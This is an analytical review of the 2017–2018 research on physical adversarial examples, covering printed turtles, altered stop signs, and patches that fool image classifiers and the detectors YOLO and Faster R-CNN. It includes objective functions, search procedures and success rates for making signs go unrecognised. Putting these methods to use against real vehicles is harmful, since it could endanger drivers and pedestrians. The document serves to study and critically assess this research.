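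Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested 200 textures on ten simulated objects in the conference version, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). The classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of views on average, but this rate varied much more between examples than it did for flat pictures. For two 3D-printed objects, they also included random errors in colour, lighting and camera noise in the search, because their printer did not reproduce colours accurately. They then photographed each object 100 times, walking around it and moving it up and down to vary the view.

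| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), LabSix announced that the classifier mistook the turtle for a rifle at every viewpoint, but its own count contradicts this. The last column matters more for road safety, because if a car fails to recognise a stop sign, it hardly matters what the software calls it instead. The classifier failed to recognise the turtle in 98 photographs out of 100 and the baseball in 90.

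The angle varied far more here than it does for a car on a straight road, and the distance varied far less. The farthest camera position in the search was only 1.2 times as far from the object as the nearest. In December, Lu and two other Illinois authors pointed out that such objects fool classifiers from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance". The criticism is fair for the turtle and the baseball but not for the July cat, which covered a fivefold change in scale, though only as a digital file.

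### How far the reply reached

The reply refuted the general claim that changes of scale and angle are enough to defeat adversarial examples. Luo and colleagues had supposed that a network's tolerance for objects of different sizes and positions doesn't extend to perturbations. That seems to be true of perturbations built for one view. But an attacker can find a pattern that the network responds to about as consistently as it does to a real object, and the search is quick and uses ordinary methods.

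A moving camera therefore isn't a defence in itself, because an approaching car changes the view in ways that are easy to predict. An attacker who knows roughly which changes to expect can include them in the average. The 2018 paper makes the same point about software defences that shift or rescale a picture at random before classifying it.

The Illinois group had asked whether anyone could construct examples that were adversarial for most viewing conditions, so in a narrow sense Athalye had answered their question rather than contradicted their experiments. But he presented the images as a challenge to the claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick, and they were much weaker evidence against that claim. None of the pictures showed a road sign, nobody drove towards them, and the target was a classifier rather than a detector. The attacker also had full access to the network in all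 the experiments. Forsyth's conclusion that more research was needed still held after the reply.

In October, Lu and colleagues at Illinois reported another weakness in the pictures. They wrote that the cat designed for different scales had slightly blurred fur, which most people would probably not notice. The cat designed for both scale and orientation had "significant visible artifacts", and they thought almost everyone would see that someone had tampered with it.

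Athalye and colleagues reported that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations. A picture that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller change than one that also has to survive shifts and rescaling. If the range is wide enough, no perturbation works. None would survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value, for example. The method also gives no guarantee outside the range the attacker chose. A pattern for a real sign would have to work throughout a car's long approach, despite slant, blur, weather and printing errors, so it would probably be easy to see.

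It is less clear whether that protects a car. The Illinois group's own patterns in July were visible too, and a visible pattern can fool software just as well as a hidden one. People are more likely to notice a visible pattern and have the sign replaced, but an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed also has simpler options. Quartz suggested that a black marker and some poster board might work as well, and mentioned a Carnegie Mellon professor whose Tesla had read a highway junction sign as a speed limit of 105 miles per hour.

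The larger gap is that Athalye's images targeted a classifier rather than a detector. To hide a sign from a detector, an attacker must lower the score of every box on it. Lu and colleagues added in October that these boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so a pattern would also have to survive shifts within the box. Athalye had used similar random shifts in position, but for a whole picture rather than for dozens of overlapping boxes.

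Still, the averaging is not specific to classifiers. An attacker can replace the logarithm in the formula with the stop-sign score of a detector's strongest box, and minimise the average instead of maximising it. The Illinois authors' own attack in December had this form, but used frames from real videos instead of simulated views. Other groups applied expectation over transformation to detectors in 2018.

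## July to October 2017: altered stop signs that fooled classifiers but not detectors

Before the end of July, eight researchers at the University of Washington, the University of Michigan, Stony Brook University and Berkeley returned the dispute to road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) covered stop signs with printed posters or stuck patches on them, and a sign classifier classified most of them as speed limit signs. The team presented this as a reply to the Illinois group, which had supposed that changing distances and angles would keep such signs from working. They wrote that their result implied "immediate security and safety concerns" where neural networks control cars.

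In July the team described one classifier, and by September it had added a second. The success rates below come from the September version, which the Illinois group answered. The conference version, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), repeated the main results for stickers, which fooled a classifier in 100% of lab images and 84.8% of video frames.

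### Posters and stickers

The attack averages over views, as Athalye's did, but with real photographs in place of simulated transformations. The attacker photographs the sign from several distances and angles and in different light, which gives k pictures x₁ to xₖ, and then looks for one perturbation δ that solves

minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ + (1/k) · Σ J(f(xᵢ + M · δ), y*)

Here y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and J is high when the classifier f gives that label a low probability. M is a mask, equal to one where the attacker may change the picture and zero elsewhere. It confines the pattern to the sign, because the attacker can't alter the background. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets that term's weight. The team also added a penalty, borrowed from Sharif and colleagues, for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

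For a poster, the mask covers the whole sign, so the team printed a full-size stop sign with faint changes all over it and laid it over the original. For stickers, the mask covers only parts of the sign. The team first tried one shaped like the words "LOVE HATE", which was meant to pass for graffiti and worked only some of the time. They then searched over the whole sign, penalizing the number of changed pixels instead of the size of the changes. The remaining changes were concentrated in a few small regions, so they put rectangular masks there. The search filled these with solid black and white, and the team hoped people would take the result for abstract art.

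Some of the success came from manual adjustments. White patches printed on ordinary paper didn't look fully white on camera, so the team used photo paper. Shrinking the pictures mixed the stickers' colours with those of the surrounding sign, so the team made every sticker larger than the search had specified.

### Two small classifiers and a phone on a car

Both classifiers take 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The first has three convolutional layers and a final layer. The team trained it on 4,597 pictures of 17 kinds of US road sign, and it labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The second is a somewhat larger public design for German signs. The team replaced the German stop signs in its training data with American ones, and this classifier was 95.7% accurate.

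Neither network can locate a sign in a street scene, so the team cropped each photograph or video frame to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. The angle went up to 60 degrees at the shortest distance. At 25 feet and beyond, the camera faced the sign directly.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 m) before the sign on a straight road, and drove past it at up to 20 mph. They recorded two videos of a sign and classified every tenth frame, though using every fifteenth made no significant difference. An image counted as a success only if the classifier labeled the altered sign as the intended speed limit and had correctly classified an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

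| Attack | Classifier | Stationary images read as the chosen speed limit | Drive-by frames read as the chosen speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | US signs | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| "LOVE HATE" stickers | US signs | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Black and white rectangles | US signs | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| Black and white rectangles | German signs | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

The attack on the German-sign classifier missed its target label in three of the 15 images, but the classifier labelled one of those "keep right", so it recognised the stop sign in only two. With the graffiti stickers, the other classifier recognised the stop sign in four images, all taken from 10 feet or closer.

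The stationary results are of little use for judging whether a car would brake in time, because all 15 positions were closer to the sign than the minimum stopping distance from 30 mph, which Evtimov and colleagues put at about 45 feet. The drive-by tests cover distances at which a car could still stop. In those tests, the team traced the failures of the rectangles to frames taken within about 5 feet of the sign, when the car was too close to stop.

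Those failures probably make the attack look slightly weaker than it was. If the phone recorded 30 frames a second, sampling every tenth frame at a steady 20 mph would give one frame every 3 m, so at most one frame per drive would come from the last 5 feet. The attack on the US-sign classifier failed on five frames, which suggests the car was moving very slowly by then and the closest views are over-represented. Over most of the approach the classifier was wrong nearly every time, and a majority vote over recent frames would have given the wrong label.

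The team did the same with a right-turn sign, altering only the arrow. The US-sign classifier misclassified it in all 15 images, 11 times as a stop sign. This is weaker evidence because the classifier had only 92 example pictures of that sign, compared with 500 of stop signs, and some of its wrong answers had a confidence below 20%.

### The same signs in front of two detectors

In August the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, described the work as confusing "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars". This claimed more than the experiments had shown. Evtimov and colleagues had explained in an early version of their paper that a car typically uses a detector to find objects and a classifier to tell one sign from another, and they had left attacks on detectors to future work.

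Lu and three colleagues at Illinois centred their October reply on this distinction. They ran standard pretrained versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the attackers' own material. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs printed in the attackers' paper, which showed each sign from five positions. On the videos from the attackers' website, both detected the poster and sticker signs about as well as real ones. When the attackers supplied the videos at full resolution, YOLO did better and Faster R-CNN detected the altered signs "very well".

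The authors made the comparison by eye. They published the videos with the detectors' boxes drawn on them and gave no frame counts because, they wrote, the effects were "so strong that there is no point in significance testing".

That is reasonable for a large effect. The posters and rectangles had fooled the classifiers in about 85% of frames or more, and anyone watching would notice if a detector lost a sign that often. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If a pattern delayed the first detection by ten frames, a car at 20 mph would travel another 3 m before the detector found the sign, and few viewers would notice this when comparing two drives. Frame counts grouped by distance would have shown the delay.

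### What a close crop does to distance and angle

Lu and colleagues treated the attackers' crop as a substitute for the box that a detector draws, and gave several reasons why it was a poor one. The first was that a tight crop undoes most of the change that an approaching camera produces. The table shows how much, using the earlier example of a camera with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees. It follows a sticker 10 cm wide on a 30-inch sign, first in a frame reduced to 608 pixels for a detector and then in a crop that fits the sign exactly.

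| Distance | Sign in the detector's frame | Sticker in the detector's frame | Sign in the crop | Sticker in the crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 80 pixels | 10.5 pixels | 32 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 10 m | 40 pixels | 5.3 pixels | 32 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 20 m | 20 pixels | 2.6 pixels | 32 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 50 m | 8 pixels | 1.1 pixels | 32 pixels | 4.2 pixels |

As the distance grows from 5 to 50 m, the sticker shrinks to a tenth of its size in the detector's frame but stays the same size in the crop, where it only gets blurrier because the camera recorded the sign with fewer pixels. Cropping can also remove slant. A sign seen from 60 degrees to the side looks half as wide, but a crop that fits it tightly and is then stretched to a square restores its full width. On this view, the classifier received nearly the same picture every time, so its consistent errors are weak evidence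 that a pattern can survive changes of scale and angle.

The Illinois researchers had to infer how tight the crops were because the attackers' paper didn't describe the procedure. They relied partly on the printed drive-by frames, where close-fitting yellow boxes surround the signs. Two details in the attackers' account suggest that cropping did not remove every effect of viewpoint. When the camera was at a large angle to the sign, the stickers came out narrower after resizing, so the attackers widened the physical stickers to compensate. They would not have needed to do this if the crops had stretched every sign back to full width. The rectangles also stopped working in the last few feet.

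Faster R-CNN also does its own cropping, cutting each proposed region out of its feature map and reducing it to a fixed size before labelling it. Lu and colleagues partly conceded this difficulty, accepting that a detector's box may well reduce the effects of angle and scale, at least for flat objects like signs. If so, their first argument applies mainly to YOLO, and the case that Faster R-CNN is not vulnerable depends more on where it places its boxes.

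### Thirty-two pixels

Their next argument concerned resolution. In a tight crop, almost every pixel belongs to the sign and is evidence for it. With only 32 by 32 pixels, they reasoned, an attacker may need to change fewer of them to confuse the classifier. They contrasted this with YOLO, which divides a 448-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, so each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 compared with the classifier's 1,024.

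This is the least convincing of their reasons. A sticker that covers a tenth of the sign covers a tenth of its pixels at any resolution, so a sharper picture doesn't by itself make the attack harder. A larger picture may still help the detector because it shows the lettering and octagonal outline more clearly, and a larger network can use them.

The figures are also doubtful. The 7 by 7 grid belongs to the first YOLO, but the authors cited the second version as the one they ran. Course slides from the University of Washington on the attackers' later work with that version give a 19 by 19 grid. On a frame 608 pixels wide, each cell of that grid is 32 pixels across, the same width as the classifiers' input. Each prediction draws on an area larger than its cell, but the sign doesn't fill that area. Beyond about 12.5 m, a 30-inch sign is less than 32 pixels wide in such a frame, so the detector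 gets less detail than a classifier given a crop from the full-resolution video.

### Boxes that miss the sign

A detector has to find the box itself, and it rarely places it exactly. Researchers measure the error with intersection over union, the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

Suppose a stop sign 10 m away fills a 40-by-40-pixel square, and the detector draws a box of the same size that is 8 pixels too far right and 4 pixels too low. The boxes share 32 × 36 = 1,152 pixels. Together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,152 = 2,048 pixels, so the IoU is 1,152 ÷ 2,048, or about 0.56. Benchmarks commonly accept a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, so this one would pass.

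That error is large for the attacker. If the detector rescaled the box to 32 pixels, the pattern would sit more than 6 pixels from its position in an exact crop, and the 10 cm sticker is only about 4 pixels wide. A box can also be the right shape but too big. A 56 by 56 pixel box centred on the same sign has an IoU of 0.51, and the sign fills only 71% of the box's width.

Lu and colleagues cited YOLO's mean average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. YOLO scored 78.6% when a predicted box needed an overlap (IoU) of only 0.5 with the true box, and they noted that even strong detectors' scores fall fast as the required overlap rises. They thought this imprecision was fundamental, because a detector that searched many more boxes for a perfect fit would also produce more false detections. Since the boxes fit loosely, a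 pattern would have to work at many positions and sizes within the box, and the stop-sign attack had not prepared its pattern for that.

The shifted crops of Luo and colleagues give this argument some support, but their perturbations were faint, while solid black and white rectangles are about as strong as a printed pattern can be. An attacker can also account for shifts when searching for a perturbation, as Athalye did. Misplaced boxes are therefore a good explanation for why these signs failed, but a weaker reason to expect all altered signs to fail.

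It is also unclear how large the shifts usually are. A benchmark threshold sets the worst fit that still counts as a correct detection, and boxes around something as distinctive as a stop sign may fit much better. The authors knew of no research on how detectors' boxes are distributed around objects.

A detector also uses parts of the image outside the box it draws around a sign. YOLO computes the features for each cell from much of the image and doesn't separate pixels inside a box from those outside when it classifies the box's contents. A pole, a kerb and a junction could all make "stop sign" a more likely result, and an attacker who only alters the sign can't change them. The attackers' slides at the University of Washington make the same point about context. Lu and colleagues didn't settle how much context helps and argued only that a test without it was a poor model of a detector. Running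 YOLO on the same frames with everything around the sign painted grey would have given a first estimate.

### Why would errors follow the camera?

In the October paper, Lu and colleagues also raised a theoretical objection that applies to any pattern that works from many viewpoints. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Let A be the set of points that look like real pictures but receive the wrong label. An accurate classifier rarely mislabels test pictures, so real pictures rarely fall in A. Since every point in A looks like a plausible picture, A can be rare only if its volume is small. Yet attackers can find a point in A close to almost any picture. Lu and colleagues therefore imagined A as thin bubbles or tubes of wrong labels that run through the whole space.

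As a camera moves towards an altered sign, the picture changes, and the point representing it moves along a curve. If the horizontal and vertical viewing angles also vary, the curve widens into a three-dimensional sheet. For the sign to fool the classifier from every distance and angle in some range, the whole sheet must lie inside A. Even ten values each for distance and the two angles give 1,000 pictures that must all get a wrong label. The authors asked how a network would "know" to arrange its errors so neatly along changes that don't affect what the object is.

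One answer they considered is that the network sees stop signs from many distances and angles in training and learns to treat these views alike. A pattern that disrupts what it has learned in one view might then do the same in the others, so A would inherit a structure from the training pictures. They thought this could not be disproved, but nobody had proved it either. It would mean that a network generalises better across viewpoints than across labels, and they wanted compelling evidence before believing that. They preferred a simpler explanation, that the attackers' close crops had removed most of the slant and scale, so there was no large sheet to explain.

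That may be right for the cropped signs. It doesn't explain the cat that stayed adversarial from 1x to 5x, because the classifier received each enlarged view without a crop to cancel the change. So by July at least one image had fooled a classifier across a wide range of scales, and the explanation based on training seems more natural for that case.

The puzzle also depends on two questionable assumptions. The argument that A must be small holds only for images about as common as real ones. Stop signs with large black and white rectangles on them are rare, and a classifier's accuracy on ordinary test pictures is very weak evidence of how often it errs on such signs. An attacker also needs only one pattern that keeps causing errors as the camera moves, and a search that averages over many views will find one even if nearly all other patterns stop working as soon as the camera moves.

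### A failed transfer

Evtimov's team had built each pattern with full access to one small classifier, and had listed transfer as an open question for physical perturbations. The Illinois authors tested transfer by showing the signs to YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two widely used detectors. The attacks did not transfer to either one, so it was wrong to conclude from these signs that someone with a printer could hide a stop sign from such a system.

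It is harder to tell why the patterns failed against the detectors, because the detectors differed from the classifiers in several ways. They used larger networks, different training pictures and different labels. The attackers had designed their patterns to push "speed limit 45" or "speed limit 80" above "stop", but the COCO labels that YOLO uses include no speed limit signs. A pattern can raise the speed limit score in one network without lowering the stop sign score much in another.

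The Illinois authors attributed the failure to the way detectors choose and use boxes, and by December Lu and colleagues were calling this the likely reason. Testing a second, separately trained classifier on tight crops of the altered signs could have helped to separate this explanation from the change of network. If that classifier had classified the signs correctly, changing the network would have been enough to defeat the patterns, and there would have been little reason to attribute the failure to the detectors' boxes.

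The test could not show how a sign designed to fool a detector would perform. Lu and colleagues wrote, "We do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune to physical adversarial examples," and the title of their paper says only that detectors "aren't (currently)" fooled. They claimed that there was no evidence yet for such a sign. They expected that a pattern that fooled a detector occasionally, under the right circumstances, was more likely to exist than one that worked throughout a car's approach, and they called finding the stronger kind, or proving it impossible, "an important technical challenge". Three of them were soon working on it, with a pattern designed specifically to fool Faster R-CNN.

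## December 2017: the first printed signs that fooled detectors

In October, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth had seen no evidence that anyone could make a physical object that fools a detector. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry published a pattern without Forsyth. They had printed it as a stop sign, which Faster R-CNN missed in most frames. They called it surprising that such patterns exist, because detectors place their boxes so loosely.

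They also called their attack the first on any detector, which is true at most for printed objects. In March, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had altered image files so that Faster R-CNN got almost everything in them wrong. On one version of the network, mean average precision fell from 69% to 6%, although the changes were too faint to see. But they computed a new perturbation for every image, and a printed sign can't change from frame to frame. The December attack was an attempt to find one pattern that would work in every frame.

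### One pattern in sixty frames

The group filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and picked five varied frames from each video. They used 12 videos (60 frames) to build the pattern, five to decide when to stop the search, and five to test the result.

The pattern is a flat picture of a stop sign, called the texture T. In every frame, the researchers marked the eight corners of the real sign by hand and matched them to the corners of T. The resulting mapping shrinks and slants T to fit the sign in that frame, and scales the perturbation to the sign's average brightness. With T pasted in, each frame looks roughly as if the altered sign were on the post.

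Faster R-CNN then processes the frames, and the search tries to lower

Φ(T) = (1/N) · Σ max φ(b)

where φ(b) is the stop-sign score of box b, max picks the highest-scoring box in a frame, and the sum runs over the N frames. Unlike in July, only the score that decides whether the detector reports the sign counts. The group also tried lowering the maximum score among all the stop-sign proposals, but the average worked slightly better.

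At each step, the program computes a gradient for every frame, maps it back onto the flat texture and averages the results. It then changes every colour value by 1 out of 255 in whichever direction lowers Φ:

T ← T − (1/255) · sign(∇Φ(T))

The search stalled when it took larger steps, and the group gave two reasons. First, the sign has a different size in each frame, so the program must enlarge or shrink each gradient to map it back, which loses detail. Second, the slope of the network's output differs across a huge number of tiny regions, so the slope at one point poorly predicts the score a long step away. The search therefore needed hundreds or thousands of small steps. That is enough to repaint the sign completely, since 51 steps in one direction reach the limit the group had set in July and 255 turn a black pixel white.

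The group made three patterns this way. For the first, which I will call the free pattern, they set no limit on the change and stopped the search once the pattern fooled the detector in more than 90% of the validation frames. The penalised pattern had the same stopping rule, but its objective included a term, λ · ‖T − T₀‖², that grows with the pattern's distance from an ordinary stop sign T₀. The extreme pattern had the same penalty, but its search ran for a large fixed number of steps. The penalty greatly changed how the patterns looked, but their differences from an ordinary stop sign were still not small.

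### Why more views need a larger change

A tiny change to a single picture was enough to fool Faster R-CNN. The detector found the sign in all ten clean pictures and in none of the altered ones. In one example, the group changed only the sign, and the detector labelled it a vase. The group saw no practical significance in fooling a detector on a single picture, because the change only has to work from one view.

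The patterns had to alter the sign heavily to work across many views. In digital images, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 110 frames with the free pattern, 10 of 110 with the penalised one and 1 of 40 with the extreme one. In the 25 frames from the five test videos, it found the sign in no frames with the free pattern and in one with the penalised pattern. Athalye's cat had failed at scales between the five he optimised for, but here 60 fixed frames were enough for the patterns to work on new approaches to the sign.

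An experiment with faces gives the clearest evidence that the size of the perturbation matters. The group filmed five videos of a still face, took 20 frames from each, and looked for one perturbation that would hide the face from a detector based on Faster R-CNN. They repeated the search with perturbations of different sizes.

| Size of change | Faces detected in the 60 frames used to build it | In 20 validation frames | In 20 test frames |
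|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Medium | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| Large | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The small change hid the face in every frame the search had used but failed in most of the others. Only the large change carried over to new views. This evidence comes from one face. The group had also raised the detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because the detector reported faces too readily. The higher threshold made the face easier to hide with all three sizes of change, so it doesn't explain why their results differed.

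Averaging over views helps explain this result because it favours coarse features over fine detail. Those features must be strong to outweigh the evidence that the object is a face or a stop sign. Athalye and colleagues had found the same trade-off with classifiers.

### Three signs on a real post

To test the patterns outdoors, the group printed them, cut out the signs and stuck them to a real 30-inch stop sign. They then filmed the signs while driving past, with a clean stop sign nearby for comparison.

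| Pattern | Printed sign, found by Faster R-CNN | Clean sign, found by Faster R-CNN | Printed sign, found by YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) | 154 of 185 (83%) |
| Penalised | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) | 129 of 201 (64%) |
| Extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) | 105 of 209 (50%) |

On these totals, only the extreme pattern clearly worked, although all three had been very effective in digital form. The group suspected that differences in the camera, lighting, views and printing were responsible. Their stopping rule probably contributed too. A search that stops as soon as it fools the detector in 90% of frames may leave many scores just below the detection threshold, and a slightly inaccurate print can push them back above it. The search for the extreme pattern ran for many more steps, which gave it more chance to push scores well below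 the threshold.

### Trees, sky and a smaller clean sign

The totals combine very different conditions. The group sorted the frames by background and distance, labelling distance only as far, medium or near. The counts for the extreme pattern are as follows.

| Background and distance | Printed sign, Faster R-CNN | Clean sign, Faster R-CNN | Printed sign, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, far | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
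| Trees, medium | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Trees, near | 8 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Sky, far | 14 of 55 | 20 of 51 | 27 of 55 |
| Sky, medium | 3 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 21 of 26 |
| Sky, near | 48 of 51 | 45 of 51 | 36 of 51 |

Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected the printed adversarial sign in 17% of frames and the clean one in 92%. Against the sky, it detected them in 49% and 63% of frames, respectively. The group acknowledged that poor contrast between the dark sign and the dark trees might explain the misses. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues later objected in *ShapeShifter* (2018) that the sign was hard even for a person to see.

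A dark print with no adversarial pattern might also have gone undetected against the trees. The group could have checked this by printing a sign with the same colours in scrambled positions. Xie and colleagues had included a similar control in their digital attack. When they shuffled the perturbation at random, the network that had dropped to 6% scored 69% again, so the drop depended on how the pixels were arranged, not just on how much they changed.

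Low contrast can't explain the digital results, because Faster R-CNN also missed the free pattern in all 65 frames with a sky background. Low contrast could still explain much of what happened with the printed signs.

The clean signs bias the comparison in the opposite direction. They were 20 inches wide and the printed ones 30 inches, so a clean sign looked as small as a printed one 1.5 times as far away. This made the clean signs harder to find, so the comparison understates the effect of the patterns. The size difference, rather than the pattern, probably also explains why, for the free pattern against the sky, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 62 of 104 frames but the clean one in only 29 of 106.

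Lighting or exposure may have mattered even more than size. The group tested a darker and a brighter version of each print. In the far frames against the sky, Faster R-CNN found the clean sign in 20 of 27 frames in the test of the darker extreme print, but in only 2 of 117 frames in the other five tests. Over all distances in that test, it found the clean sign in 60 of 67 frames and the altered one in 43 of 67. With the brighter print the rates were almost equal, at 20 of 61 and 22 of 65. The evidence that the extreme pattern works against the sky therefore comes from a single set of frames.

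The evidence from the trees is stronger, despite the doubt about contrast. Faster R-CNN detected the brighter extreme print in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for the smaller clean sign. A majority vote over those frames would not have reported the printed sign.

Distance also matters for the free pattern, which hid the sign only from far away and so looks useless in the totals. In the far frames against trees, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 12 of 34 and the clean sign in 33 of 34. At medium and near range, it found the altered sign in 46 of 47.

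In December the printed signs fooled the detector mostly at long range, and the detector recovered as the camera approached. In July the group had assumed the opposite about attacks at a distance. The group fitted a statistical model to the digital and printed results to see which conditions best predicted whether an attack succeeded. The choice of detector mattered most, then whether the sign was printed, then distance. They concluded that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign. For a driver, a late detection can be as bad as none, but without distances in metres it is impossible to say whether a car would still have had room to brake.

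The group built the patterns using Faster R-CNN, but they also had some effect on YOLO. The group estimated that the digital versions fooled YOLO about half the time. That matches the results against trees, where YOLO missed the sign in 57 of 104 frames, but against the sky it missed only 18 of 156. Transfer therefore also depended heavily on the background. YOLO detected the extreme print in 105 of 209 frames, but for the printed signs the group did not count how often it detected the clean sign. The result could therefore reflect the pattern, the background or YOLO's difficulty with small objects.

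### What smoothing removed

In November 2017, Guo, Rana and colleagues reported in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that simple image processing could undo many attacks on classifiers. The Illinois researchers tried two such methods on their own pictures. They left out image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean photographs, because it is too slow for a detector that has to keep up with a camera.

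One filter shrinks the picture to half its resolution and then enlarges it again. The other reduces total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, while keeping the picture close to the original. A row of pixels with the values 100, 104, 100 and 104 has a total variation of 12, and setting every pixel to 102 reduces this to zero but changes each one by only 2. A row with the values 100, 100, 200 and 200 has a total variation of 100, and flattening it would change every pixel by 50. The filter therefore removes faint ripples and mostly keeps strong edges.

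| Attack | Sign found with no filter | After halving and enlarging | After reducing total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes, one per picture | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Free pattern, on file | 1 of 110 | 8 of 110 | 8 of 110 |
| Penalised pattern, on file | 10 of 110 | 18 of 110 | 9 of 110 |
| Extreme pattern, on file | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Extreme pattern, printed | 78 of 209 | 72 of 209 | 85 of 209 |

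Both filters restored every detection in the pictures with small changes, but they barely affected the patterns made for many views. The printed signs are a less demanding test because the printer and camera had already removed much of the finest detail.

Lu and colleagues proposed that tiny and large perturbations work differently. A tiny perturbation relies on "numerical accumulation", in which many small pixel changes add up, and any slight disturbance spoils the effect. A large one relies on "pattern recognition", in which the network responds to the perturbation as it would to a learned shape or texture, so the effect survives blurring just as the network's response to a real object does.

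This is plausible, but the filter test gives it little support because there is a simpler explanation. Halving the resolution removes about as much detail as doubling the distance, and the group had built these patterns from frames taken at many distances, so the search had already selected for features that survive a loss of detail. The patterns were also much stronger, so more of each one remained after filtering. A better test would scale up a single-image perturbation to the same strength as the others and then filter it. If the detector still recovered, strength alone would not explain why the other patterns survived filtering.

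Smoothing isn't a reliable defence even against small changes. Guo and colleagues had tested the filters against attackers who did not know about them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how an attacker can get past the same filters by including them in the search. The attack uses expectation over transformation and approximates the gradient for steps that have none.

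### Is the box a natural defence?

The group concluded that the box prediction step "acts as a form of natural defense", because they could get only large perturbations to work across views. This builds on their October argument that loosely fitting boxes disrupt a pattern.

The digital attack by Xie and colleagues gives this idea some support. They found that a perturbation could fool Faster R-CNN on every box it proposed for the clean picture and still fail, because the detector proposed different boxes for the altered picture and might label those correctly. They solved this by attacking about 3,000 overlapping boxes per picture instead of about 300, so that any new box would be close to one they had already attacked. This took more computation, but the change to the picture remained invisible.

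The Illinois group's results also count against the idea. Tiny changes fooled Faster R-CNN on single pictures, even though the detector had to propose boxes there too. Large changes were necessary because of the range of views, which has the same effect on classifiers. To separate the two causes, the group could have run the same search on the same 60 frames against a classifier that received accurate crops. If the classifier had also needed a large change, the box step would explain little of the detector's resistance.

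Their practical observation has held up better than their explanation. In reviewing earlier patch attacks on traffic signs, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) still describes effective patches as inevitably conspicuous.

### Two stickers on a stop sign

The December posters covered the whole sign. The group also tried confining the pattern to a small region, since a sticker would be easier to use. This mostly failed, even though they allowed extremely large changes and ran the search for a very large number of steps. In digital images, the localised patterns sometimes hid a distant stop sign but never one at medium or close range, and they did not work on faces at all.

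Later that month, most of the team behind the speed-limit stickers reported fooling a detector. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put two coloured rectangles on a real stop sign, one above the lettering and one below. They took phone pictures and a short video and ran the second version of YOLO on them with its default threshold of 25%. In the video, YOLO found the sign only when the camera was close. The team pointed out that a car which detects a stop sign from a few feet away probably can't brake in time.

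The team then ran Faster R-CNN on the same video. The stickers also fooled that detector in "many of the video frames", although the team had designed them for YOLO.

This was weaker evidence than the Illinois counts. The note contains no frame counts or measured distances, and the team withheld the algorithm for a later paper, so nobody else could repeat the attack. Chen and colleagues complained about this and described the video as a short-distance indoor experiment. The video showed that stickers can hide a sign from YOLO, but not how often, from how far away or in what light.

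### What a failed attack says

Two groups had tried to hide a stop sign by altering only part of it, and one had succeeded. They had attacked different detectors, which may explain the different results. The Illinois group attacked Faster R-CNN, and in its own tests the choice of detector had predicted success better than anything else. The following year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) disclosed their algorithm in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their results fit this explanation, since outdoors the algorithm's stickers fooled Faster R-CNN much less often than YOLO.

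The two groups also searched for patterns differently. In their first attempts, Eykholt and colleagues found that a pattern stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the search. The Illinois group instead used the sign's positions in its video frames. Eykholt's team also found that pixelated patterns lost their effect with distance, so they penalised total variation. One of the Illinois filters removes total variation, so it has less to remove from a pattern with very little of it.

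Nobody changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them made the difference. The results were also more similar than they first appear. The localised Illinois patterns worked only on distant signs, when they worked at all, and YOLO detected the sign with the stickers once the camera was near.

The Illinois failure did not show that no good localised pattern existed, only that one search against one detector had not found one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. One working example proves a weakness, but a failed search may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. They therefore advise testers to try hard to break a defence with attacks designed for it. Their co-authors included Goodfellow and Papernot,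 who had criticised the July experiments on similar grounds.

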